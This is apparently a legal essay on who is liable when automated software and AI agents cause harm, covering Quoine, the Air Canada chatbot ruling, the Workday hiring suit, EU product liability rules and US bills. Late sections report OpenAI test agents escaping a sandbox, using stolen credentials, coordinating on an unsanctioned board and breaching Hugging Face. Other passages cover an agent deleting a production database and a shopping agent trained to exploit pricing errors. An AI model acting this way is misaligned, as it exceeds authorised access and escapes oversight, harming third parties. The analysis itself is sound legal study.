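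The majority concluded that he hadn't. Boonen had started with a much higher fallback price, cut it to 50 and then to 10, and the trial judge accepted that he had legitimate reasons for the changes. The price was mainly meant to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in highly unusual conditions. Boonen thought a trade at that price unlikely and hadn't considered in any detail how one might happen. The majority also held that the two customers were mistaken about whether the exchange would work properly, which was not a term of their contracts with B2C2.

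The majority held that the programmer need only have had that type of mistake in mind, answering commentators who had objected that a programmer can't know about a mistake that hasn't happened yet. They also counted knowledge gained at any time from the writing of the program until the contract was made, including the knowledge of whoever was running the program. So someone who discovers that their software is about to profit from other people's errors, and leaves it on for that reason, can't rely on having written it innocently.

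### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. Boonen had more or less answered this at 6:15 the next morning, when he emailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote, and he didn't think that using one should bind a trader to a deal that anybody would recognise as the result of a malfunction.

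Mance thought the majority's test was almost impossible to meet. Quoine would have had to prove that Boonen foresaw this particular breakdown or believed no trade at his price could ever have another explanation. The test also left out the best evidence of a mistake, the state of the market that night.

The majority considered it "wholly artificial" to imagine a human review, because the traders had agreed to let programs make their contracts and hadn't bargained for a chance to check the results. A practical argument also supports the majority's view, since software can quickly resell what it has bought. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already used nine other exchanges to sell nearly a third of the bitcoin. Mance answered that a court could refuse to cancel a trade if an innocent third party would suffer, and that nobody had argued this here.

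Mance's result is attractive because it would have denied B2C2 a windfall of perhaps millions of dollars. But the majority's result left the loss with Quoine, which had forgotten the passwords and could have included a proper cancellation right in its terms. A court that wants companies to look after their automated systems might well prefer the majority's result, even though it is hard on Quoine.

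### Does the reasoning fit a language model?

The majority's method requires software that is deterministic and whose behavior a person chose. B2C2's software met both conditions, as conventional programs usually do. A learned classifier with frozen settings can give the same answer to the same input every time, so it may fit the court's definition of deterministic, but no programmer chose that answer. Training adjusted a very large number of values until the classifier did well on examples, and nobody can trace a single decision back to a person's reason for it. A language model often fails the first condition too, because its output is usually partly random.

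In a passage that Mance quotes, the trial judge wrote that he expected the law to develop as disputes arose, particularly where a computer might be said to have "a mind of its own".

Suppose a shopper's AI agent buys a $2,000 laptop from a retailer's AI agent for $8, which is also a 250-fold error. If the shopping agent's developer had instructed it to look for pricing mistakes and buy before the seller noticed, the majority's test would work well, because a plain English instruction would be better evidence of intent than most program code. But if the developer had only rewarded the agent in training for paying low prices, and the agent had learned from this to exploit pricing errors, nobody would have had the relevant knowledge when they built it.

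The retailer's best chance would then be to prove that the developer or the shopper found out later and let the agent carry on. This part of the majority's test applies easily to AI and may be the most useful part, because developers and deployers learn a lot about what an agent will do by watching it work.

Mance's test doesn't need a programmer, since anyone can see that $8 is the wrong price. But it helps only with glaring errors. In the earlier example of 400 mistaken refunds, each was for a believable $490, so a reasonable person looking at any one of them would have noticed nothing odd.

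*Quoine* fits a policy author better than the developer of a model. A fixed approval rule is deterministic even if the agent making the requests isn't, and a person chose its limit. A court could ask the operations manager who set a $500 refund limit which refunds it was meant to allow, much as the trial judge asked Boonen about his 10 bitcoin figure. Boonen could explain each change he had made to that figure, but a manager with no record of why the limit is $500 would find it harder to explain.

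The result should give the manager little comfort, though. Boonen benefited from never having thought in detail about when the fallback price would apply, because a claim of mistake depends on knowledge, and the parties to a contract don't owe each other a duty of care merely because they are dealing with each other. The same evidence could hurt a defendant in a negligence claim, because a policy author who never considered what a broken tool would do to a refund limit may well have failed to take reasonable care, even without guilty knowledge.

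### Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

American legislation starts from the same point as the majority in *Quoine*. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, programs acting for two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what the programs did or the terms they reached. A person can also form a contract with a program, for instance by pressing a button they know will complete a purchase.

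The Act calls such a program an "electronic agent". The definition depends on whether the program acts without a person's review, not on whether it is deterministic. A language model that places orders by itself therefore seems to qualify, and the retailer in the laptop example couldn't escape the sale merely because no employee had seen it.

Section 14 settles only whether a contract can exist. It leaves the contract's terms to other law, so an American court would still have to decide whether a glaring mistake undoes the deal. Under Section 10, an individual who types 11 instead of 1 when ordering from a program can undo the error if the program gave no chance to correct it, provided they act promptly and haven't benefited from the goods. Section 10 doesn't help the retailer, because its own program made the mistake.

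A customer might also argue that the agent had no authority to make the purchase. Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that someone who repeatedly lets an agent do a certain kind of task may have given it implied authority to do so. Knowingly keeping the benefit of an unauthorised deal may also count as approving it afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. A shopper who learns about the $8 laptop and keeps it would have trouble disowning the purchase. Separate rules govern whether a consumer can dispute the payment.

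### The Air Canada chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offered reduced fares to bereaved passengers. According to its chatbot, they could claim the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot's reply linked to a page with the real policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused to pay. A representative later admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

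In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

Air Canada had argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Frankfurt Kurnit treats the "separate legal entity" argument as the airline's own, but the wording is Rivers's summary. He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. (California now has a statute that bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy.)

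The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly making an untrue or misleading statement that the claimant reasonably relies on. Most of the elements were easy to establish. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling them a service, and the chatbot's answer was wrong. Relying on that answer was reasonable because a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. Rivers also believed Moffatt's evidence that they wouldn't have flown at the last minute at full fare.

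The finding of carelessness is less well supported. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and Rivers didn't discuss how the airline had tested or monitored it. He relied on the wrong answer and on the airline's failure to explain why customers should have to double-check information on its website. Taken at face value, this reasoning comes close to making a company liable for every false answer. Suppose another airline had tested its chatbot on 10,000 questions about fares, found three wrong answers and fixed them. If the chatbot then gave a fourth wrong answer, the airline could seriously argue that it hadn't been negligent, and *Moffatt* would offer little guidance on whether it was right.

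No court has to follow the decision. Lerners, a Canadian law firm, notes that the tribunal hears small claims of up to C$5,000, and Business Law Today acknowledges that this was "not a court decision". Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case without an oral hearing. In an email to a legal discussion group, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Steve Hedley (2024) called the ruling a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem only superficially. A higher court would probably reach the same result on these facts, but it would have to consider more carefully what reasonable care for a chatbot involves.

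### Workday's screening software

Derek Mobley, an African American man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers he had applied to. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer turned him down. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

American discrimination law applies mainly to employers, and Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument at an early stage of the case. The discrimination statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, in the older legal sense of a person or company that acts on another's behalf. Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers have delegated to it a job they traditionally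 do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. It makes no difference whether the vendor uses software or people.

Lin tested Workday's position with an example in which a vendor knows that its tool screens out everyone who went to a historically Black college, but the employers using the tool don't. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the law didn't cover the vendor either, apparently nobody would be liable. This kind of responsibility gap appears whenever one company has the knowledge and another is the only possible defendant, even if the machine learns nothing unpredictable.

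Under the ruling, a vendor isn't the employer's agent if its software simply applies criteria the employer set, any more than the maker of a spreadsheet would be. The same distinction could apply to approval policies. When AWS's gateway applies a refund limit that a customer wrote, AWS looks like the spreadsheet maker. Anthropic's auto mode classifier applies mostly Anthropic's own rules and has to interpret what the user wanted, so it looks more like the screening described in Mobley. But Lin was interpreting the word "agent" in employment statutes, which don't cover a deleted database.

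### Where the Workday case stands

In 2024 Lin, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, decided only that Mobley's complaint described a valid claim. At that stage a court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true. Lin also found that Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday was an employment agency, that it intended employers to discriminate, or that it aided discrimination under California law. His main surviving theory was disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, regardless of intent.

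In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the age discrimination claim go forward as a collective action, which other people with the same claim can join. The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs since September 2020 and whose applications Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The ruling was preliminary and applied a lenient standard, and its only direct effect was that potential members would receive notice of the case. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 a judge also let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state.

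More than 15,000 people have joined the collective. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break it up and to refuse to certify wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that each employer's recruiters decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

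In one of its arguments, Workday compares 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature with nearly 500 that hadn't. The plaintiffs report the same outcomes from both groups in their declarations, rejection or silence. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because most applicants for most jobs get rejected or hear nothing. Suppose a feature lowered the interview rate for older applicants from 10% to 6% and raised it for younger ones from 10% to 12%. Most applicants in both age groups would still report rejection or silence, but older applicants would be half as likely as younger ones to get an interview.

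### Knowledge, care and role

| | Quoine | Moffatt | Mobley |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the decision turned on | What B2C2's programmer knew | Whether the airline took reasonable care | Which job employers had handed to Workday |
| What has been decided | Quoine broke its contract | The airline owed C$812.02 | The claims may proceed, with no finding of liability |
| Records that mattered | The programmer's evidence about his prices, and his email | The customer's screenshot and emails | The complaint and Workday's descriptions of its products |
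| Records that were missing | Any sign that B2C2 knew of the fault before the trades | The airline's contract terms and its own evidence of the fare | Applicants' ages, and proof of who was scored |

How much ignorance helps a company whose agent causes harm depends on the kind of claim it faces. B2C2 won its case because of its ignorance, but Air Canada was liable even though nobody showed that its staff knew the chatbot was wrong. Workday could lose on disparate impact even if it didn't know about the disadvantage and wasn't careless.

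Judges can also draw opposite conclusions from the same record. Mance took Boonen's email the morning after the trades as proof that the mistake was obvious. The majority read it as the reaction of an innocent man, because someone who had planned to exploit a breakdown would hardly have reported it urgently.

Moffatt had a screenshot, and Air Canada failed to produce the contract terms it was relying on. It also offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers inferred that the evidence wouldn't have helped the airline. He accepted the C$380 per flight that an employee had quoted to Moffatt by phone. When one company's agent deals with another's, there may be no customer to take a screenshot, and the companies' own logs may be the only evidence. A company that doesn't produce its logs risks the same inference.

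In the Workday case, Lin expected in 2025 that the necessary data would be available. Workday could see which customers had switched on AI features and could retrieve applicants' scores with the customers' consent. Its contracts generally barred it from looking at applicants' personal data, except under a court order. Lin thought graduation years would often serve as a substitute for ages. But by November 2026, Workday was arguing that the plaintiffs' data contained no ages, and that their expert had therefore not analysed age. Without ages or a reliable substitute, the plaintiffs will struggle to show that the software disadvantaged older applicants.

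## The European Union's product liability rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software. Claimants will also get more help with evidence than the plaintiffs in the Workday case. If a manufacturer withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume that the product was defective. However, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage.

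### When the rules start

A directive requires the EU's 27 member states to pass national laws with a given content. The deadline for this one is December 9, 2026, and the new rules cover products that reach the market from that day on. (The original text covered products launched "after 9 December", which left out the 9th itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May.)

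Many countries will be late in passing laws to implement the directive. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by about August. Twelve countries had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along, and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Some countries may have passed laws since, but Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on December 4 that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

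If a country has missed the deadline for writing the directive into national law, a claimant there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. Courts must instead apply the existing national law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows.

It is also unclear how the start date applies to an agent that launched in 2025 and is updated every week. The 1985 rules still cover older products, but the directive treats a substantially modified product as reaching the market on the day it was modified. A major update could bring an old agent under the new rules, but a minor one would not.

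### Software as a product

The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it as part of a business, which protects most volunteers who publish tools for agents. A company that gives its agent away to attract customers is not exempt.

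A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that "a person is entitled to expect". Courts judge this by the expectations of the public at large. They also consider foreseeable use of the product, including predictable carelessness. The directive gives the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. Someone approving their hundredth prompt of the day is in a similar position.

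A warning can't make a defective product safe, so the warning in Anthropic's documentation for auto mode wouldn't be enough to protect the company. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Matthias thought it unjust to hold the maker of his learning lift responsible, but the EU has decided otherwise, at least for the kinds of damage the directive covers.

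If a product exists to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm does, a court must consider whether it failed to do so. An approval classifier arguably belongs in this group. But people don't expect a smoke alarm to detect every fire, and a court would have to decide how many harmful actions the public should expect a classifier to miss. Anthropic's published miss rates would be useful evidence for both sides.

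A developer can escape liability by proving that even the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. That would be hard for a developer that had published its miss rate. According to Reed Smith, Finland doesn't allow this defence.

### Who is liable

| Party | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Whenever its defective product causes covered damage |
| Component maker | If its defective component made the whole product defective |
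| Importer or authorised representative | If the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Fulfilment company (one that stores and ships goods) | If the manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or representative inside it |
| Distributor | If no liable firm in the EU can be identified and, a month after being asked, it has named neither one nor its own supplier |
| Online marketplace | As for a distributor, but only if an average consumer would think the marketplace, or a trader under its control, supplied the product |
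| Firm that substantially modifies a product and puts it back into use | As its manufacturer |

A firm that puts its own name on someone else's agent also counts as the manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) warns companies. If the agent relies on another firm's defective model, the injured person can claim the full amount from either firm, and the one that pays can then try to recover a share from the other. No contract can exclude or cap this liability towards the injured person, so neither firm can rely on its terms of service, including the fee-based caps that limit what suppliers owe their business customers.

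A developer that builds a volunteer's free tool into a commercial agent is liable for defects in the tool, even though the volunteer is not. But if the agent only provides a way to connect tools and the user picks one from a public registry, the developer hasn't consented to that tool as a component. The developer might still be liable for a defect in the agent itself, because courts consider how a product can be expected to behave when used with other products.

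Updates extend the manufacturer's liability. Normally, a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It can't use this defence for software under its control, and control lasts as long as it can supply updates. Suppose an update loosens an agent's default approval rules, as an Anthropic update did for pushes to a project's main branch, and the agent then deletes something it would previously have left alone. The developer can't avoid liability by showing that the version the customer first downloaded was safe.

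### Two deletions

Suppose a company releases a file-tidying agent in January 2027, with a classifier that approves deletions without asking the user. Anna, who lives in Budapest, tells it to remove duplicate pictures from her laptop, and it deletes all her family photographs. The agent also deletes a small booking company's production database, much as Cursor's agent did at PocketOS.

| | Anna's photographs | The company's database |
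|---|---|---|
| Is the claimant a human being? | Yes | No |
| Does the directive cover the damage? | Yes, as destruction of private data | No, because the data were for professional use |
| What can the claimant recover? | The cost of restoring the files, and perhaps something for distress | Nothing under the directive |

A self-employed photographer would pass the first test but fail the second. The exclusion applies to data used even partly for work, because the EU feared that too many people would sue. If Anna had sold prints of some of the photographs, the developer could argue that those files were professional data. The rules do cover physical property used partly for work, so she could claim for a laptop she used for both work and family if the agent ruined it.

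Anna's claim may also be worth very little. If a specialist charges her €450 to recover the files, she can claim that amount. The 1985 rules set a €500 threshold for property damage, but Januschewsky notes that it is disappearing. Hungarian law determines whether she can also get compensation for distress, and if she had a backup, she may have no loss to claim. Few people would sue over €450, but if the same faulty update had cost 1,000 users €450 each, a consumer organisation could bring a collective claim for €450,000.

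The directive doesn't clearly settle whose use of the data counts when a company stores data for private customers. If a photo storage company's agent wiped its customers' albums, the company couldn't claim under the directive, but the customers might be able to, because to them the pictures are private. The developer would reply that the storage company was using the data professionally.

### How Anna would get her evidence

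Anna has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. She first presents facts that make her claim plausible, such as her instruction to the agent and a list of the files that disappeared. At her request, the court then orders the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can make the developer compile a readable timeline from its raw logs, and can also protect trade secrets. The developer can ask for Anna's evidence too, including her settings.

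If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The court also presumes a defect if Anna shows that the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If an agent deletes every photograph when told to delete duplicates, that might well count as an obvious malfunction, in which case Anna wouldn't have to argue about disclosure.

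Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that kind of defect. For example, lost files are typical of a faulty check on deletions.

The developer might instead disclose everything it has, yet nobody can explain why the classifier approved the deletions. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for Anna, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to her loss, is likely, and she doesn't have to explain how the model works. Finland and Sweden have drafted a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", but Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows this.

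The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. For instance, its log might show that Anna saw a list of the files and confirmed the deletion, or that a different program deleted them.

### When the log is missing

The effect of a missing log on the developer's case depends on why it is missing. The court presumes that the product is defective if the developer has the log but won't produce it, or if the law required the product to be able to keep a log and it couldn't.

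Anna is in a weaker position if the developer never kept a log and no law required one. A court can order disclosure only of evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so the developer has withheld nothing. She would have to argue that the missing log makes proof excessively difficult. If the court agreed and she showed that a defect was likely, the developer would have little evidence to rebut the presumption.

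This gives developers a mixed incentive. They may have to hand over detailed logs that contain the evidence their opponents need, and they can't be caught withholding logs if they keep none. Most would probably still be wise to keep logs, since a log is the best proof that a user approved an action.

If the only log is on the model supplier's servers, Anna may have to sue that supplier as well, as the maker of a component, because the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

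### Is a permissive approval policy a modification?

Suppose instead that the agent asks before every deletion by default. Anna takes her laptop to a repair shop, which sets the agent to approve everything automatically and runs it to free up space. The agent deletes the photographs. The shop is the deployer and chose the policy that approved the deletion.

The developer might argue that the shop had modified the product. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a hazard, changes the nature of a hazard or increases the risk. Switching on a setting that the developer supplied increases the risk, but the developer should have foreseen that change. If the shop had instead rewritten the agent's code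 to remove the check and then put the altered agent to work, it would be liable as a manufacturer unless it proved that the defect was in a part it hadn't changed.

Arguing that using the setting is misuse is not much more promising, because foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. A developer that offers a setting like Claude Code's bypass mode can expect people to use it.

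A permissive policy will therefore usually not count as a modification or a misuse. It can still help prove a design defect if the public could expect an agent to keep deleted files for a few days whatever the setting. The shop's carelessness doesn't reduce what the developer owes Anna, though the developer may be able to recover some of that money from the shop under national law. If Anna had chosen the setting herself, a court could reduce or refuse her compensation.

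The shop owes Anna nothing under the directive, so she would have to sue it for negligence or breach of contract. The directive generally holds the developer liable for a defective agent even when the policy author made the worse decision. This helps victims, who can sue one company that probably has money or insurance, but it gives policy authors little reason to be careful.

### Logging and oversight under the AI Act

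The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, regulates how companies build and use AI systems. Five of its articles are especially relevant to approvals and records:

| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Developer | Design the system to record events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | Developer | Design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it |
| 19 | Developer | Keep the logs it controls, normally for at least six months |
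| 25 | Importer, distributor, deployer or other third party | Take on the developer's duties after rebranding the system, substantially modifying it or turning it to a high-risk purpose |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep the logs it controls, normally for at least six months |

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action, so software could approve routine ones, provided trained people could understand what the system was doing and stop it. The article also requires developers to help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The only results that two people must confirm before anyone acts on them are those from certain biometric identification systems.

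These duties cover only high-risk systems. National Law Review lists AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The duties would normally cover software that screens job applicants, as Workday's does, but not an agent that tidies photographs, writes code or issues refunds.

In July the EU postponed most of the high-risk duties. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone systems now have until December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, and systems built into regulated products have until August 2, 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. It also narrows the definition of a "safety component", one of the routes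 into the high-risk category, to exclude AI meant only for purposes such as automation or convenience.

The delay weakens the product liability rules. If a product can't keep a log, a court can presume from this that it is defective only if some law required it to keep one. Article 12 won't require logs from stand-alone systems until almost a year after the directive takes effect, and it will never require them from most agents. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and connected devices, may fill part of the gap, because it will require many products to record access to data and changes to it.

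### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

The booking company that lost its database might still have a negligence claim under national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove. The directive would have let courts order developers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, even before a lawsuit began. If a defendant refused, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care.

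The proposal would also have made causation easier to prove. Suppose the booking company proves that the developer carelessly released an update without testing how it affected deletions. The company still has to prove that the agent wouldn't have deleted the database if the developer had run the tests, which may be impossible with a language model. Under the proposal, a court could have presumed that the careless release led to the agent's action if this was reasonably likely.

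The proposal would have helped the company only modestly. Because its agent isn't high-risk, the company could not have used the new disclosure orders, and it would have got the presumption of causation only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. The proposal also left the question of whether a company can recover a purely financial loss to national law.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. It formally withdrew the proposal on October 6, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*.

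Supporters of the withdrawal thought the EU had enough rules. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, wanted to implement the AI Act fully before proposing anything new, Euronews (2025) reported. A Liberal member of the European Parliament called the proposal "profoundly unnecessary" in Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, and said stakeholders knew of no case that existing law didn't cover. National governments had also been very reluctant about the proposal, Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament in October 2026, Soares (2026) reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*.

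Axel Voss, the German conservative who was leading Parliament's work on the proposal, said withdrawing it would leave a "fragmented patchwork of 27 different national legal systems", according to Euronews (2025). His adviser Kai Zenner argues in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* that the proposal would have given companies no new duties in how they design AI. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, points out that the Act's fines punish companies without compensating victims, and that fault and causation remain hard to prove.

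Benifei has the better argument about existing law. The booking company is "covered" in that it can bring a claim, but it may have no realistic way of proving one, and the proposal was meant to address that problem. Voss's complaint about the patchwork is weaker, because the proposal would have harmonised only the rules of evidence and left each country to define negligence. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a 2024 study for Parliament recommended a broader regulation covering all software. That could have helped the booking company more, but governments that resisted the narrower proposal would probably have resisted this one too.

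## The Hugging Face breach and American liability proposals

The European Union has made developers liable for at least some kinds of damage caused by their products' unexpected behaviour. The United States has no such federal law. This became a political issue in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data.

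### What the records showed

On July 16, Hugging Face announced that a swarm of autonomous agents had hacked into part of its infrastructure. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, OpenAI reported on July 21 that the agents were its own and had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment. Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that the agents used stolen credentials and were looking for information they needed to complete a task. OpenAI called the behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented".

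METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then reconstructed how the agents had worked together. More than 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 carried out the attack. Other developers have since disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic said its models had hacked three organisations during testing, and Meta and Google also reported breaches.

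The facts are much clearer than in the PocketOS deletion. OpenAI had built the models, deployed them and set the limits on what they could access, so it was the developer, the deployer and the policy author. That made it easy to establish whose agents were involved, but it didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken the law or owed anyone money.

### Intent in the federal hacking law

The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without authorisation. A company normally commits this crime only if someone who works for it has the necessary knowledge or intent. If an employee had told the agents to break into Hugging Face, prosecutors would have a simple case. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told Tucker there was no sign that anyone had, and that an agent's own intention would be "pretty hard to attribute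 to the companies".

Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, thinks the department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. The Act punishes reckless damage, but only if the access was intentional, so a badly sealed test environment probably wouldn't be enough. Prosecutors would have a better case if staff had learned that the agents were inside another company's systems and let them continue. The majority in *Quoine* also treated what a trader learned while the software was running as relevant.

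A prosecution looks unlikely. In September, FBI Director Kash Patel suggested that the bureau would focus on people who create models to commit crimes.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

On September 29, the legal nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI violated California's computer crime law by accessing Hugging Face's systems, or causing something else to access them, and by taking or using data. Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026) reports that LASST wants a court order to prevent further hacking. The case is at an early stage, and OpenAI calls it "completely without merit".

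The California law also requires the defendant to have acted knowingly. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. What OpenAI knew, and when, will matter a great deal, because knowing that agents sometimes misbehave is different from knowing that these agents were breaking into another company's servers.

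LASST may also be the wrong plaintiff. The statute allows the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data to sue for damage or loss. Hugging Face could sue on that basis, but LASST would have to prove a loss of its own or find another legal basis for suing.

### The defence that AB 316 removes

LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law in force since January 1, 2026. Under this law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

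AB 316 leaves the other defences in place. A defendant can still deny that its AI caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or show that somebody else was partly at fault. The law doesn't create a new claim, so the plaintiff still has to prove negligence or some other legal wrong. LASST skips this step when it argues in its complaint that OpenAI is "both the developer and deployer" and "thus responsible".

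AB 316 may therefore not help LASST much. OpenAI can't defend itself by saying the agents acted alone, but it can probably still say that no employee knew what the agents were doing. LASST has to prove knowledge as part of its claim, and denying knowledge is different from blaming the AI.

Suppose the retailer in the refund example sued the agent's developer in California for negligence. The developer couldn't use the agent's autonomy as a defense, but it could blame the lookup tool's false reports or the retailer's failure to cap total refunds. If the court allowed the claim and a jury put 70% of the fault on the retailer, the retailer would recover $58,800 of its $196,000 loss.

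AB 316 may change few results, because courts were already unlikely to accept this defence. The tribunal in the Air Canada case rejected a similar one without a statute barring it. The law mostly saves claimants from having to argue against the defence.

### Four proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to decide who is liable. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses.

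| Proposal | Who is liable | Standard | Deployer's position | Records or registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Developer | Negligence, breach of an express warranty, or strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect | Liable if it substantially modifies or intentionally misuses the product, or if the developer can't be made to pay | Foreign developers must name a representative in the US, listed in a public registry. No register of AI agents or duty to keep logs |
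| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Developer and operator, for hacking | Developer: lack of reasonable safeguards, if it knew or should have known the agent could hack. Operator: knowledge that the agent would recklessly cause damage | Liable as the operator | None reported |
| CLAIM Act, a draft (Trahan) | Developer | Strict liability | Not reported | None reported |
| AI AGENT Act (Warner) | Provider of a consumer's agent, to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Loyalty to the user and the care of an ordinarily prudent person | No rule on who bears losses | Providers register with the FTC and keep real-time auditable records |

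The AI LEAD Act, proposed in September 2025 partly in response to the deaths of teenagers who had used chatbots, would treat AI systems as products. American courts have usually treated software as a service, which product liability law does not cover (Haykel, 2025, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*).

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, defines a product's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer couldn't escape a claim just by saying that it never designed its agent to act that way. The claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Contract terms couldn't "unreasonably" limit the developer's liability, so the fee-based caps in suppliers' contracts might not be enforceable. According to the sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement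 in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm occurred before then.

The Hawley–Murphy bill would amend the federal hacking law to address the problem of intent. Accounts of its standard for developers differ. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's announcement referred to reckless design. A later summary, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), describes a standard much closer to negligence, under which a developer is liable if it should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. The difference matters because the bill carries criminal penalties, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, which would be a harsh punishment for ordinary carelessness.

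This bill would protect operators more than developers, because a prosecutor would have to show that an operator knew the agent would cause damage, which is close to showing intent. OpenAI was both developer and operator in the Hugging Face case, so a prosecutor would presumably have chosen the developer standard, which is easier to meet.

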